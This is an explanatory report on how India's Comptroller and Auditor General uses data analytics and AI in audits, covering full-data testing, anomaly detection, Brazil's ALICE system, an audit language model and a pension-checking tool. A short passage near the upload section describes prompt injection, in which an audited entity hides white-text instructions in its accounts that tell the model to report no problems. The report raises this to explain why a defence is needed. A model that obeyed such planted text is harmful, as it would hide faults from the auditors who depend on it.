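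AI can also create work for auditors. Suppose a program saves each member of a four-person field party five eight-hour days of reading, or 160 hours in total, but flags 300 payments that each take an hour to check. The party then has 140 more hours of work than before. The extra work may be worthwhile if many of the flags are correct.

Jobs in the accounts and entitlement offices look more exposed to automation. Staff there check pension papers against fixed rules, and faster checks would not increase the number of pension cases. The planned pension tool would take over the first check of each case, although an officer would still make the final decision.

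## Testing every transaction instead of a sample, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025 the CAG met more than 100 heads of office in New Delhi and set out a move from auditing samples to analysing entire datasets. According to the CAG of India's *CAG concludes 32nd Accountants General Conference* (2025), audit teams would also systematically use the vouchers, sanctions and payment receipts that the Department's own accounts offices hold. The Tribune reported the same month that auditors now had to do a desk review of an audited entity's databases before fieldwork. A year later, Kumar found that patterns in several departments' data were driving the audit plans for 2026–27, whereas planning had conventionally centred on the unit.

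Full-data testing means running a check on every recorded transaction instead of a sample. People still examine only the transactions the checks pick out.

### From a database to an audit observation

The auditors first have to obtain the data. They can look up a single voucher by logging in to the entity's system, but they usually need a copy of the tables to query millions of records. Three deputy CAGs and the chief technology officer said in the CAG of India's *CAG Makes Strategic Shift to Remote Auditing* (2025) that access varies significantly between levels of government and between departments. In Tamil Nadu, the auditors had access to more than 20 databases. Where the data are complete and reliable, the CAG wants auditors to do the whole audit remotely. Elsewhere they do a "hybrid" audit, mostly at their desks, with short visits to check particular matters.

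The reported figures for system access are 182 undertakings, 53 entities by remote access and 97 through other platforms. The last two add up to 150, so the three figures may count different things. The CAG audits more than 750 central and 1,700 state undertakings, so 182 is about 7 per cent of the total, and at most a quarter of the central ones. The figures also don't show whether auditors can see all of an undertaking's records or only its ledger.

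Next, the auditors reconcile the data to a control total, a figure from another source that the records should add up to. If a treasury paid out ₹500 crore under a scheme but the scheme's file adds up to ₹480 crore, then ₹20 crore of payments are missing from the test. The CAG is well placed to do this because his accounts offices compile the states' monthly accounts. A missing payment and a duplicate of the same size cancel out, so an incomplete file can still match the total. Auditors can therefore also count the records and look for gaps in the voucher numbers.

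They then link databases through something the records share, such as a bank account or tax number. Linking a pension file to a register of deaths, for example, shows which pensions continued after the pensioner died. Matching by name is much less reliable, because it can merge two men called S. Kumar or count one man twice if he spells his name in two ways.

Once the auditors have linked the data, they can check it against fixed rules. A query in SQL, a language for searching databases, might list every scholarship that went to a family above the income limit. Such checks need no AI and give the same answer each time, and the auditor can point to the rule behind every flag. Much of the CAG's data-led work is done this way. In Telangana, dashboards built with ordinary commercial software run 15 types of check on each of the 38 grants in the state's accounts, according to the CAG.

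Machine learning is more useful when nobody can write the rule in advance. The audit office in Uttarakhand built a web application called AuditWise, which combines rules with an algorithm called Isolation Forest. The algorithm picks a random feature of the payments, such as the amount, and splits them into two groups at a random value. It keeps splitting the groups this way until every payment is alone. If 999 payments are between ₹10,000 and ₹1 lakh and one is ₹50 lakh, the first cut-off for the amount has a 98 per cent chance of falling between ₹1 lakh and ₹50 lakh, which isolates the large payment. The algorithm repeats the whole process many times and gives the highest anomaly scores to payments that take few splits to isolate on average.

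AuditWise users choose a "contamination level", the share of payments to treat as anomalies. At 1 per cent, the tool flags 500 of an office's 50,000 payments, even if all of them are in order. An unusual payment may be legitimate, such as the last instalment on a dam, while a clerk's thefts of the same small sum every month may look normal.

The auditors rank the flags and investigate the most serious ones in the field. AuditWise gives them a checklist for each project and details of the vouchers to examine. The auditors then question the audited entity, which may have a good explanation. For instance, a payment after a pensioner's death may be a family pension that the widow receives in the same account.

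### The GST audit

The largest published example covers GST returns for 2017–18. The CAG had been asking for nationwide data since 2016 and had it by the time of this audit. According to the CAG, an audit office in Bengaluru designed the tests and ran them centrally on 209.34 crore (about 2.1 billion) transactions from around one crore taxpayers. The tests were rule-based and checked, for example, whether firms had claimed a tax credit after the deadline or when the supplier had not paid the tax.

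The tests found about 51.72 lakh (5.2 million) deviations, or one for every 400 transactions. Checking them all, at an hour each, would have occupied more than 2,900 auditors for a year. So although the computer tested every transaction, auditors followed up only a sample. The Bengaluru office selected 27,517 high-risk transactions, roughly one for every 190 deviations, and 3,336 high-risk taxpayers.

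For the selected transactions, auditors sent observations to the tax authorities without a visit. For the selected taxpayers, they began with a desk review and asked for ledgers, invoices or contracts only where they had found a particular risk. They also audited the local tax offices that should have spotted the problems. Nine central and 31 state audit offices did this work at the same time.

The CAG of India noted that the queries used by the 40 offices were centrally validated. If two offices each wrote their own query for late tax credits, they might define "late" differently, and their results would not be comparable. But a mistake in a central query will affect all 40 offices, so the query must be tested on cases with known answers before they use it.

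The CAG reported a higher rate of deviations than in audits of the older taxes up to 2015–16, and said the tax authorities accepted the findings at an "exceptional" rate. The comparison with the older audits does not show how much the new method contributed. Firms were filing GST returns for the first time in 2017–18 and probably made many mistakes. The new cases also came from a national risk ranking, while local offices had chosen the older ones largely by judgement. The higher rate could therefore reflect better selection, more mistakes by first-time filers, or both.

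### Stamp duty and scholarships

Remote auditing and full-data testing often go together, but an office can do one without the other. In Telangana, auditors examined the department that registers property deeds and collects stamp duty, a tax on such documents. They logged in to its database of registered documents from their own office, first for units in Hyderabad and later for others, but still read only a sample of the documents. They sent queries by official email and gave the units five days to answer. The main gains were less travel and a clear record of who had replied.

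The Telangana office also plans to visit each remotely audited unit every three to five years, because some documents are not online and auditors have to inspect the physical stamp papers. A dishonest registrar may therefore have several years before an auditor checks the paper documents.

In an audit of scholarships for minority students and those from disadvantaged castes and tribes, Kerala's auditors analysed all the records and linked scholarship applications with school enrolment, admissions, treasury and bank payment data. They used standard database and audit software, including Excel. They traced the money from approval to the student's account, which showed where applications stalled and transfers failed.

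Linking the databases can reveal people who should have received money but did not. A list of payments contains only people who were paid, so auditors need a second list, such as school enrolments, to find those who were not. The Kerala audit found that eligible students had missed out on scholarships because of problems with the portal or registration, and that some scholarships for women or for study abroad had gone to ineligible people. The auditors also surveyed 1,200 students. The CAG did not say how many findings came from the databases and how many from the survey or the files.

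### Fraud in benefit schemes

In September 2025 the CAG told state finance secretaries that AI and machine learning had helped his auditors find "a large number of fraudulent cases in many states" in benefit schemes. The CAG of India's *News Digest* (2025), a collection of press reports, has several accounts of the speech. None includes the states, the number of cases or the money involved, so readers cannot tell whether he meant proven frauds or cases that had only been flagged.

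Business Standard reported that Odisha's KALIA scheme for farmers paid ₹782.26 crore to 1.27 million ineligible people and another ₹107.64 crore to 128,000 people with incorrect bank details. The newspaper did not say whether the auditors used AI. Some ineligible farmers may have applied in good faith, and the average payment to an ineligible person was about ₹6,200, so pursuing each case could easily cost more than it recovers. The CAG listed the outcome as a link between the scheme's data and other databases, which may stop such payments in future.

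The CAG's tool for checking beneficiaries' photographs, called ARTIFACIAL INTELLIGENCE, runs on an ordinary desktop computer and makes much the same checks as the earlier experiment with trainees' photographs. In an audit of welfare for construction workers in Delhi, it processed 1.98 lakh images and marked 35,093 of them, nearly 18 per cent, as duplicate or invalid.

The CAG described the results as leads for auditors. The 35,093 images include both repeated faces and unusable pictures, so the total is not necessarily the number of false workers. A clerk may have uploaded the wrong file for a genuine worker. The CAG has not published how many of the leads turned out to be false claims.

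In February 2026 the CAG was developing an "audit toolkit" for welfare schemes with tens of crores of beneficiaries. Bhardwaj reported that staff without technical skills would be able to upload images and have the toolkit flag duplicate beneficiaries and "ghost" beneficiaries who exist only on the list. That month, an order by one of the CAG's field offices listed CAG Parakh, a "document and image analytical tool", among the Department's AI projects (CAG of India, 2026). It is unclear whether the toolkit and Parakh are new versions of the Delhi tool or separate products. None of the three has a published error rate.

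### Ten thousand flags

A test with a low error rate can still flag too many payments for auditors to check. In the earlier example, 100 of a million payments are improper. If a test catches 90 of these but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, the auditors get 90 correct flags and 9,999 false positives. Fewer than 1 per cent of the 10,089 flags are correct. At an hour per flag, a field party of four would need about 315 working days to check them all.

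If 5 per cent of the payments were improper, the same test would correctly flag 45,000 and wrongly flag 9,500, so 83 per cent of its flags would be correct. An accuracy figure from a scheme with many errors is therefore a poor guide to how a tool will perform in one with few.

Ranking helps when auditors cannot check every flag. If they have time for 500 and choose them at random from the 10,089, they would find about four or five improper payments. If a risk score puts 60 of the 90 improper payments in the top 500, they would find all 60. They can also rank flags by the money at stake. A flag with a 2 per cent chance of being right on a payment of ₹50 lakh has an expected value of ₹1 lakh, while one with a 50 per cent chance on a payment of ₹10,000 has an expected value of ₹5,000. But ranking by money will nearly always put contractors first and small pensions last.

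Auditors can also combine tests. If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 81 improper payments and 100 proper ones will fail both. Flagging only these payments shortens the list from 10,089 to about 181, of which 45 per cent are improper, but it misses nine more improper payments than the first test alone.

In practice, false positives from different tests often have a common cause. A misspelt name may make a legitimate payment fail both an identity check and a bank account check. If half of the first test's false positives also fail the second, about 5,000 of them remain and fewer than 2 per cent of the flags are correct. It therefore helps to combine very different kinds of evidence, such as a bank record and a photograph.

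Auditors still need to check some low-ranked and unflagged payments at random, however the payments are ranked. These checks could reveal a common fault that nobody had written a test for.

### Measured results from Brazil

Brazil has published far more about how its auditors handle such flags. Its Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the internal auditor of the federal executive, began building ALICE in 2014. The system collects public tenders every day, tests them and emails alerts to auditors and the purchasing bodies. It started from a list of 21 common ways that tender documents restrict competition.

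*ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, describes three kinds of test. The first searches the documents for suspicious wording, the second checks suppliers against government databases, such as registers of banned firms, and the third uses statistics and AI to detect excessive prices. In 2025 the system processed about 500 tenders a day with 37 automated tests.

In 2021 ALICE screened 139,566 purchases, of which 35,461 were within the CGU's remit (Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, 2022, *Alice*). These produced 4,528 alerts, but the CGU's audit system recorded an analysis of only 646, or 14 per cent. Officials may have dealt with others informally. Still, the problem seems to be the same as in the GST audit, where the computer found far more than the auditors could pursue.

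The quality of the alerts is less certain. Dantas and Martins, in *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, examined 17 alerts from 2021 on three state-owned technology and telecoms companies and found that 13 were unfounded and one was still under review. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 17 with these results would be compatible with a true share of valid alerts anywhere from about 7 to 50 per cent. The companies also follow a different procurement law from ordinary government offices, which may have caused extra false alarms.

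The few valid alerts led to changes in three tenders, for which the CGU recorded a financial benefit of R$18.4 million. About 90 per cent of that came from a single purchase of a modular data centre. Dantas and Martins estimate that the benefit equals roughly 60 years of an auditor's salary. A tool whose alerts are wrong three times out of four can therefore still save more than it costs, provided that checking an alert costs little and some of the faults are expensive.

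From 2019 to June 2022, the CGU counted R$9.7 billion in tenders that public bodies suspended or cancelled after alerts. This is the value of the tenders rather than the money saved, and a suspended tender may go ahead later in a corrected form. OECD OPSI's *Robot Alice bid contract and notice analyser* puts the financial benefit for 2019 to 2022 at R$1.3 billion, using the CGU's own method of calculation.

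Another advantage of ALICE is that auditors can object to a tender before anyone signs the contract, so there is no money to recover. The CAG's auditors, by contrast, mostly examine money that the government has already spent or failed to collect.

The CGU reviews its tests and switches off those that perform poorly. Borges and colleagues write that fewer false positives have made users trust the system more, though they don't give the current false-positive rate. To review tests this way in India, the CAG would need a record of what happened to each flag across his field offices.

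### From eight months to three

The main measured benefit claimed for the CAG's data-led audits is speed. In pilots on establishment expenditure (largely the pay of government staff), direct benefit transfers (DBT, welfare payments made straight into recipients' bank accounts) and public works, the audit cycle reportedly took three months, down from six to eight. In November 2026 the CAG said that analysing data before fieldwork guides the enquiries and has shortened the cycle, according to Hindustan Times.

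A large reduction in audit time is plausible, because a team that arrives with a list of suspicious vouchers does not have to spend weeks leafing through files to choose some. But an audit can also be faster because it covers less, and the claim comes without the number of audits, a comparison group or any count of the errors the auditors found or missed.

The choice of offices could explain part of the gain. Pilots tend to run in offices with digital records and keen staff, which might have finished early with the old method too. The true reduction is also smaller if obtaining and cleaning the data takes two months and the audit cycle is counted only from then. The first audit of a scheme may need those two months, while a repeat audit could reuse the queries.

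A shorter audit cycle does not always mean less work either. Ten people working for three months use 30 months of staff time, while four people working for seven months use 28. The CAG could settle much of this by randomly choosing which of several similar offices get the new method, then having a second team recheck some payments in both groups.

Borges and colleagues, who promote ALICE, similarly claim that an audit based on an alert can take as little as eight days, against an average of 400 for a conventional one. But the alert-based audit reviews one tender, while a conventional one may cover a whole programme. Brazil's federal audit court (SAI Brazil), which has its own version of ALICE, reports a narrower measure in *ALICE 360 V2.0* (2025). In a pilot, its procurement auditors completed four investigations in the three hours they had previously needed for one. This compares like with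 like more closely, although it also doesn't measure the quality of the investigations.

The CAG has begun to use the method more widely, though he has not yet published such evidence. Data-led remote and hybrid audits became part of his standard approach in 2025–26, and his auditors had completed more than 60 remote audits of central undertakings by late November 2026, Asianet Newsable reported. One field office sent its teams to a five-day workshop in February 2026 and told them to use data-led audits for public works, establishment spending, social schemes and receipts.

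At least 21 finished reports in "recent years" relied substantially on data analytics, satellite or other geographic tools, or AI, and 13 of these analysed entire databases. The CAG signed 249 reports in 2025–26 alone, so even if all 13 came from that year, they would make up only about 5 per cent of that year's reports. More may follow, since a report can take years to reach a legislature.

### What complete data cannot show

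A complete database contains only what somebody entered, so if an official collects a fee in cash and pockets it, there may be no record to test. Comparing the database with other data sometimes reveals the gap. AuditWise, for example, checks contractors' royalty forms against the mining department's data. This can expose a contractor who built a road with illegally mined stone, but not if neither database has any record of the stone.

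False entries are harder to catch when they are consistent with other records. The repeated digits that The Federal reported in the skills scheme's bank details were easy to spot because they were so crude. A careful fraudster would enter a relative's real account. The payment would then match the bank's records, and the total would match the treasury's.

An audit of prisons in Tamil Nadu covered 2017–18 to 2021–22. The prisons bought raw materials, which prisoners used to make goods for other government departments. Auditors compared the purchases with the suppliers' GST returns and found discrepancies that pointed to fraud. None of the suppliers had generated an e-way bill for the materials.

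The prison department did not produce its order registers for finished goods for four of the five years. The auditors had gate passes, which recorded goods leaving the prisons. They visited 78 government offices that had supposedly received the goods and found that the goods had not arrived. According to the CAG, prison officials had misappropriated the stock. The auditors used the data to decide where to look, but they needed the visits to establish that the deliveries were false.

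Public works raise the same problem. A contractor's bill, the engineer's measurement and the payment can all agree even if the road is two centimetres too thin. Satellite images may show that a road exists, but not how thick the asphalt is, so someone has to drill a hole to measure it. This is a good reason for the CAG to use hybrid audits for public works, as his office in Haryana did in a pilot.

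### Looking for cartels

The CAG also wants to use complete procurement data to find firms that secretly agree on their bids. He described the idea at a Competition Commission of India event on 20 May 2026. According to ABP Live, he said his modernised systems "will identify" repeated bid rotation, suspicious clusters of vendors, unusually similar prices and a concentration of contracts. Maps of cartel risk by sector and region "may eventually" follow. He did not report that the systems had found any cartels.

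In bid rotation, firms take turns winning contracts while the others submit bids that are too high. If three firms were equally likely to win each of 12 contracts, the probability that they would win them in a strict repeating order would be about 1 in 89,000. But a national search might cover several hundred thousand groups of firms, so a few would show this pattern by chance. Honest firms may also take turns, because a builder who has just won a large contract is busy and bids high for the next one.

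AuditWise already does a simpler version of part of this work. It checks for bidders with the same phone number, email address or internet address, and for tenders that gave firms little time to bid. Checking for shared phone numbers will miss a cartel whose members use different ones, but a match is stronger evidence of collusion than a pattern of wins because rival firms have few innocent reasons to share a number.

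Brazil's experience suggests that the plan is feasible but may take a long time. The country's competition authority, Cade, uses data mining and statistical tests in a system called Projeto Cérebro. Dantas and Martins describe a 2018 operation that started from the system's results, with suspicious behaviour by 13 companies, evidence of collusion in 50 tenders and signs of coordination in more than 4,700. In ALICE, by contrast, collusion detection was still listed as future work in 2025, 11 years after the project began.

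## The language model trained on inspection reports, 2025 to 2026

The CAG's offices produce 20,000 to 25,000 inspection reports a year, containing lakhs of observations, according to ABP Live. Most of these observations stay in the reports. They could show an auditor about to examine a road-building division what colleagues in other states have found in similar divisions, but nobody can read them all. IIT Madras is therefore building the CAG a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents.

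### From CAG-LLM to LLM 2.0

When the CAG and IIT Madras agreed to work together in February 2025, the CAG listed data security, digital infrastructure and joint research among the aims but did not mention a language model. Officials told reporters about the "CAG-LLM" in September. The model would give auditors access to decades of institutional knowledge, according to Business Standard's *CAG to launch portal in November* (2025). CAsansaar, an accountancy news site, reported that the first version should be ready by November 2025, but the CAG described the model as still under development that month and again in May 2026.

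The Comptroller and Auditor General does not seem to have announced a first release of the model. Some auditors probably had a trial version by early 2026, because one field office told its audit groups to name feedback teams that would report regularly to IIT Madras. LLM 2.0 may be the successor to that version.

According to Kumar, IIT Madras trained LLM 2.0 on around 65,000 inspection reports, along with the CAG's auditing standards and guidelines. The field offices write that many reports in roughly three years, so the collection is smaller than "decades" suggests. IIT Madras used either only recent reports or a selection from a longer period. The collection should grow. According to the Vice-President of India's *Vice-President Shri C. P. Radhakrishnan Graces Fifth Audit Diwas Celebrations*, the plan in late 2025 was to add more than 20,000 reports a year.

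Officials have described the model's purpose in different ways. Deputy CAG A.M. Bajaj told Mint in November 2025 that it would support predictive insights, anomaly detection and risk assessment. In May 2026 the CAG expected it to help officers identify risk areas and design audit plans. A year after Bajaj's comments, deputy CAG K.S. Subramanian described a more modest facility where auditors type a simple question and get an answer. Past reports are better suited to this than to anomaly detection, because auditors need the payment records themselves to spot one odd payment among millions. Tools such as AuditWise already search those records without a language model.

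LLM 2.0 is to have separate streams for compliance, financial and works audit, which covers construction projects. The streams could overlap, since a late payment on a road contract could belong in any of them. The CAG has not explained whether they are three models or one model with three sets of documents.

The Tribune reported that the CAG would unveil LLM 2.0 at Audit Diwas on 16 November 2026. It is unclear whether he did. Daily Pioneer's *CAG marks 166 years, highlights technology-led audit reforms* (2026), published that evening, covers his speech in some detail, including the 16 AI projects with start-ups, but does not mention the model. The Hindustan Times and Mint reports from the end of the event do not mention it either, although both cover his remarks on AI tools made specifically for auditing. The press may have overlooked the launch, or the CAG may have postponed it.

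The CAG has not named the base model either. According to The Tribune, IIT Madras developed "indigenous models" and was training them on Indian data. This could mean that it built the models from scratch or adapted existing open ones. The inspection reports alone would be far too little text to train a model from scratch. If they averaged 5,000 words each, they would total 325 million words, while developers train general-purpose models on trillions.

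The intended users are auditors, but there is no published figure for how many have access.

### Further training and retrieval

Developers can give a model institutional knowledge by training it further on an organisation's documents, a process often called fine-tuning. They take a sentence from an inspection report, such as "the division did not recover the advance", and have the model predict each word from the words before it. If the model gives "advance" a probability of 2 per cent, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. The usual measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, which is 3.9 for 2 per cent and 0.7 for 50 per cent, so the program works most to correct the worst predictions.

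After many such steps, the model has learned auditors' vocabulary and how they phrase observations. It has also learned some facts, but these are spread over billions of numbers, with no record of which report each came from. A fact in only one of 65,000 reports may leave almost no trace. If an audit office withdraws a report, the developers cannot delete it from the model and may have to repeat the training without it.

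The other method, retrieval, does not change the model. When an auditor asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Developers can add or remove a report without retraining the model, and they can show the auditor where each passage came from. But the quality of the answer depends on how well the search works. Even a model that can take in 750,000 words at once has room for only 150 reports of 5,000 words, so the search program has to leave out nearly all of the 65,000 reports.

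Many systems use further training to teach the model the language of the field and retrieval to supply the facts. The CAG has not said which of these methods LLM 2.0 uses. "Trained on" suggests further training, but Kumar also writes that the model will have "ingested" the reports, and people use both terms loosely for retrieval.

In May 2026 the CAG of India called for a separate AI platform that would use both retrieval and fine-tuning. Retrieval is among the shared services, and fine-tuning on the Department's own data comes in the third of four phases. The call does not mention the IIT Madras model. The call's requirements show what the CAG expects of such a system, but LLM 2.0 may not meet them.

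### A question about road contracts

If an auditor asks, "What faults have audits found in road contracts?", a retrieval system of the kind the CAG specified for the platform completes most of its steps before the language model starts writing the answer.

First, a program splits the reports into passages and labels each one with the audit office, year and paragraph number. If each passage were 300 words long, 65,000 reports would give about 1.1 million passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.

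The system also turns the auditor's question into a list of numbers and looks for the closest passages. It can find a paragraph about "bituminous work on a state highway" that never uses the words "road contract". The system runs a keyword search as well, which is better at finding exact terms such as a contractor's name or a clause number.

The system then has to merge the two sets of results. One common method gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points for its place in each list. A passage ranked third in one list and tenth in the other gets 1/63 + 1/70, or about 0.030, while a passage ranked first in one list and missing from the other gets 1/61, or about 0.016. Passages that both searches found therefore tend to rank highest. Another model may then compare the best 100 passages with the question more carefully and keep ten.

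The language model receives these ten passages with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite a source for each statement. Its answer might be that one division paid for a thicker layer of asphalt than its own test samples showed, and that another extended a contractor's deadline twice without charging for the delay. The auditor can open both cited paragraphs to check the answer, and will know to ask for the test samples and extension orders on the next visit.

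This answer gives examples but cannot show how common each fault is. If the archive has 8,000 paragraphs on road contracts, an auditor can learn little about the rest from the ten that the search selected. The model may still write that overpayment is "the most common" problem, because summaries often contain such phrases. To count faults, the Department would have to classify every observation by type and then run an ordinary database query. A language model could do much of the classifying, with auditors checking a random sample of its labels.

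### Dropped observations and old priorities

An inspection report records the auditors' view before the audited office has fully responded. If the office later produces a missing receipt, the auditors drop the observation about it, but the report's text stays the same. Suppose auditors drop 30 per cent of their observations on road contracts. If the system picks ten of these observations without data on which were dropped, the chance that all ten are still valid is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3 per cent.

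Governments and audited entities accepted nearly a third of the 3,742 recommendations in the CAG's final reports of the past year, according to Daily Pioneer. Some of the others may still be awaiting a reply, and a recommendation can be right even if a ministry rejects it.

The CAG has not described a safeguard specifically against dropped observations. Kumar reports that the data from inspection reports would complement the Department's existing audit management system. If that system records the outcome of each observation, the developers could attach the outcome to the passage. They would also need to know why the auditors closed the observation, because auditors also settle one when the office admits the fault and recovers the money. Filtering out every settled observation would remove some of the best-proven cases.

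Old reports also reflect where auditors chose to look. If they found serious faults in 180 of the 900 road divisions they visited and 40 of the 100 hospitals, the archive would contain over four times as many faulty road divisions as faulty hospitals, even though the hospitals had twice the rate of faults. A model that draws on the archive to list the main risks would probably put roads first, and it would leave out any kind of office that auditors had never visited.

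This could distort the audit plans that the CAG wants the model to help design. Auditors can correct for it by dividing the number of faults by the number of visits, if they also keep records of visits that found no faults. The CAG has not described such a correction. But he can also plan with the payment data used for the 2026–27 audit plans, and those data cover offices whether or not an auditor has ever visited them.

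### Invented citations and confidential reports

A language model can invent a reference to "paragraph 4.2 of Inspection Report 118" because it has learned what such references look like. In a retrieval system, a simple program can catch this by checking that every reference belongs to one of the passages the model received. A genuine reference that does not support its sentence is harder to catch. For example, the cited paragraph may describe money that a division recovered late, while the answer describes it as never recovered. Usually someone has to read the paragraph to notice the error.

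The CAG requires every AI response on the planned platform to be traceable to specific documents or data. Shortlisted bidders would have to load at least 10,000 documents and demonstrate a search that ranks results and cites their sources. LLM 2.0 contains more than six times that many reports, and search can get harder as a collection grows because more passages look relevant.

Small error rates add up over a long answer. If each citation has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all the citations in a ten-citation answer are right is about 60 per cent.

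The CAG does not seem to have published an accuracy figure for the model. Test results for well-known commercial models would be a poor substitute, since LLM 2.0's base model is unknown and its accuracy depends heavily on how it finds its material. The Department could measure accuracy itself by testing the model on 200 questions that experienced auditors have already answered, including some whose answers are not in the archive. If the model got 180 right, its true accuracy on such questions would probably be within about four percentage points of 90 per cent.

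The feedback teams could write and mark these questions. Ordinary feedback is less reliable, because auditors are more likely to report a strange answer than a plausible but wrong one. The test would need repeating whenever IIT Madras changes the model. The CAG's platform specification includes version control and logs of questions and answers, which would let an auditor show later which answer they relied on.

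Confidentiality is a separate problem, because even a correct answer can do harm. An inspection report may contain a taxpayer's details, the name of an official under suspicion or an unfixed security weakness. An auditor in one state may not need to see such details from another. Before searching, a retrieval system can exclude reports that the user is not allowed to read. Further training offers no such control, because all users share the same model and it may repeat a sensitive passage to anyone whose question happens to prompt it.

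Officials told The Tribune that data privacy and security were a top priority for the language model. The platform specification includes access rules for each role, masking of personal details and tamper-proof logs. Addressing concerns about data integrity, Subramanian said auditors could only ask questions based on the reports used to train the model and could not upload anything. That would keep false documents out of the system, but it would not stop a user from extracting confidential information.

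### Can auditors upload accounts?

Subramanian also seems to have contradicted the ban on uploads. According to Kumar, he said that "we" would upload this year's and last year's financial statements and the auditor's report, and the model would do all the calculations and show a pattern.

For example, a company's sales might rise from ₹500 crore to ₹525 crore while the money its customers owe rises from ₹100 crore to ₹140 crore. Customers would then owe the equivalent of 97 days' sales, up from 73, and an auditor would ask whether some of them will ever pay. A language model can get such calculations wrong if it writes out the digits directly, so it is safer for the model to pass the figures to ordinary software, which gives the same result every time.

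Both statements could be true if a central team uploads the accounts and other auditors only ask questions. The ban might also cover the archive of inspection reports but not the financial audit stream, or Subramanian may have meant one of the Department's separate tools for company accounts. The CAG does not seem to have clarified this.

A model that accepts uploaded documents needs much more protection against hidden instructions than one that doesn't. Auditors write the inspection reports, but the audited entity prepares its own accounts and could hide instructions in them, for instance in white text on a white page, telling the model to report no problems. In its platform specification, the CAG asks for a defence against this trick, known as prompt injection.

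Subramanian said the model's role is to assist with preliminary groundwork, not to carry out audits. Prime Minister Narendra Modi made a similar point in his message for Audit Diwas, saying that professionals' experience and independent judgement give an audit its true value, according to Asianet Newsable's *CAG Celebrates Audit Diwas Focusing on Excellence and Technology*.

The model could help an auditor find the rule that an observation has to cite, and an old report could suggest which records to request. The auditor still has to examine the contract at hand, because an overpayment in one road division is not evidence of an overpayment in another. In separate projects, the Department is developing agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, to draft observations from such records.

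### Assistants in Brazil and at the accountants' institute

In 2023, Brazil's federal audit court introduced ChatTCU, an assistant that used a general-purpose model from OpenAI and was connected to the court's own documents. An audit office that does this can start quickly and benefits when the supplier releases a better model, but it depends on the supplier's terms and has to trust the supplier's safeguards when staff work on confidential files. The CAG chose to have his own model built. The date set for LLM 2.0 was 14 months after the model was first described publicly.

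India's institute of chartered accountants has made a choice closer to the CAG's. It is developing a model with the Indian start-up Sarvam AI, according to Financial Express' *ICAI, Sarvam team up to develop LLM for CAs* (2026). Many of its members already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for audit work and tax advice, and the institute wants their clients' data to stay on its own platform. The CAG's auditors may be tempted to use public chatbots too if the official model is slow or gives poor answers.

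The institute began with less sensitive material. In 2024 it launched CA GPT, which searches the public annual reports of nearly 5,000 listed companies. The CAG could likewise give the whole Department a version of his model that contains only published audit reports, with little risk. Fewer of the paragraphs in those reports should turn out to be wrong, because ministries have already had the chance to reply to them. But the published reports leave out most of what auditors have found, and an auditor preparing to visit a single road division would probably learn more from the inspection reports.

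## Tools for pensions, income tax and company accounts, 2025 to 2026

The Tribune reported that by November 2026 the CAG had chosen three areas for department-wide use of AI: financial audit, income tax audit and the pension cases of state government employees. Officers from the AI Champions programme had demonstrated a tool for each a year earlier. In May 2026 the CAG set out detailed requirements for such tools in his call to technology companies. Most of the public detail on how the tools work comes from these requirements, which describe what a supplier would have to build and not necessarily what the officers' pilots could do.

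### Five pilots and four agents

The five pilots of November 2025 covered pensions, direct taxes, company accounts, document and image analysis, and building AI agents. The CAG called the pension tool a project and the income tax tool a proof of concept, which usually means a small trial to find out whether an idea works. In May 2026 the CAG wrote that several applications had "already been piloted", but he mentioned only internal assessments and exploratory work for pensions, assessments and scoping for income tax, and preliminary scoping for one of the financial tools. The pilots may therefore have handled only a few documents each. The CAG does not seem to have published how many cases they processed, in how many offices, or how many of their findings were correct.

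Even less is public about the Audit AI Agent Foundry, another proof of concept. In an order that the CAG of India published in February 2026, one field office described it as the application of AI "across the audit lifecycle". The name suggests that auditors would use it to build agents for different tasks. *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) describes one way to build such agents, which is to give them access to the audit software that people already use. An agent looking for duplicate payments could run an ordinary duplicate test, look up the vouchers for the matches and draft an observation. The software does the calculations, but the language model chooses the steps, so the agent can still go wrong by choosing a bad test. For example, if it matches payments by amount alone, it will report salary payments to different clerks who earn the same amount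 as duplicates.

The four priority applications of May 2026 did not include the Foundry, but the CAG asked for a design tool that could do much the same job by letting auditors who cannot program build their own agents.

### Checking a pension proposal

When a state employee is about to retire, the employee's department sends a pension proposal to the state's accounts office. In 2021 the CAG told bidders for an earlier pension system that a proposal contains the application forms, a forwarding letter and the service book, which records the employee's appointment, postings, leave and pay. Staff in the accounts office check that the papers are complete, work out how much service counts, calculate the pension and authorise payment. If something is missing, they send the proposal back. Returned proposals are presumably the "return cases" in the name of the pension tool, AI-PARAS (AI-Enabled Pension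 Authorization and Return Cases Assessment System).

The accounts offices' work is repetitive and large in scale. They serve 67 lakh pensioners in 19 states, according to the CAG of India (2025). Committed spending, mainly on salaries, pensions and interest, made up 43.28 per cent of the states' revenue expenditure in 2023–24. The CAG of India's *SOP for Data led Establishment Audit* therefore treats even small weaknesses in payroll and pension controls as a risk to state finances.

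AI-PARAS would take over the first check of pension cases. As the CAG specified it, the tool reads service books, salary certificates, calculation sheets and payment order forms, whether digital or scanned. OCR turns the scans into text, and another program picks out fields such as the date of appointment and the last pay. The tool applies the pension rules, compares its result with the department's, and gives the officer a list of missing papers, wrong sums and inconsistencies, with a reason for each. The case moves up from a clerk, known as the dealing hand, to an assistant, a senior accounts officer and then a deputy accountant general. These officers make all the final decisions, and the tool cannot sanction a pension.

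Auditors also use AI to look for salary and pension money that has already been paid out wrongly, whereas AI-PARAS checks a proposal before the first payment. At the November 2025 conference of heads of office, three state offices showed how they had used AI and OCR on records such as service books and pension files to find anomalies and possible fraud, according to the CAG of India's *Minutes of the 32nd Accountants General Conference*. The CAG said there should be "no hesitation" about such methods and that audits of salaries and pensions should always use the approach shown.

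### A service book with two missing years

Take a nurse in a state that follows the central government's pension rules. She joined on 1 January 1998 and retired on 31 December 2025 with a basic pay of ₹60,000 a month. Because she joined before 2004, she gets a pension set by a formula, whereas most later recruits have depended on invested savings. Her service book has no entries for 2009 and 2010, but her department has counted all 28 years of service.

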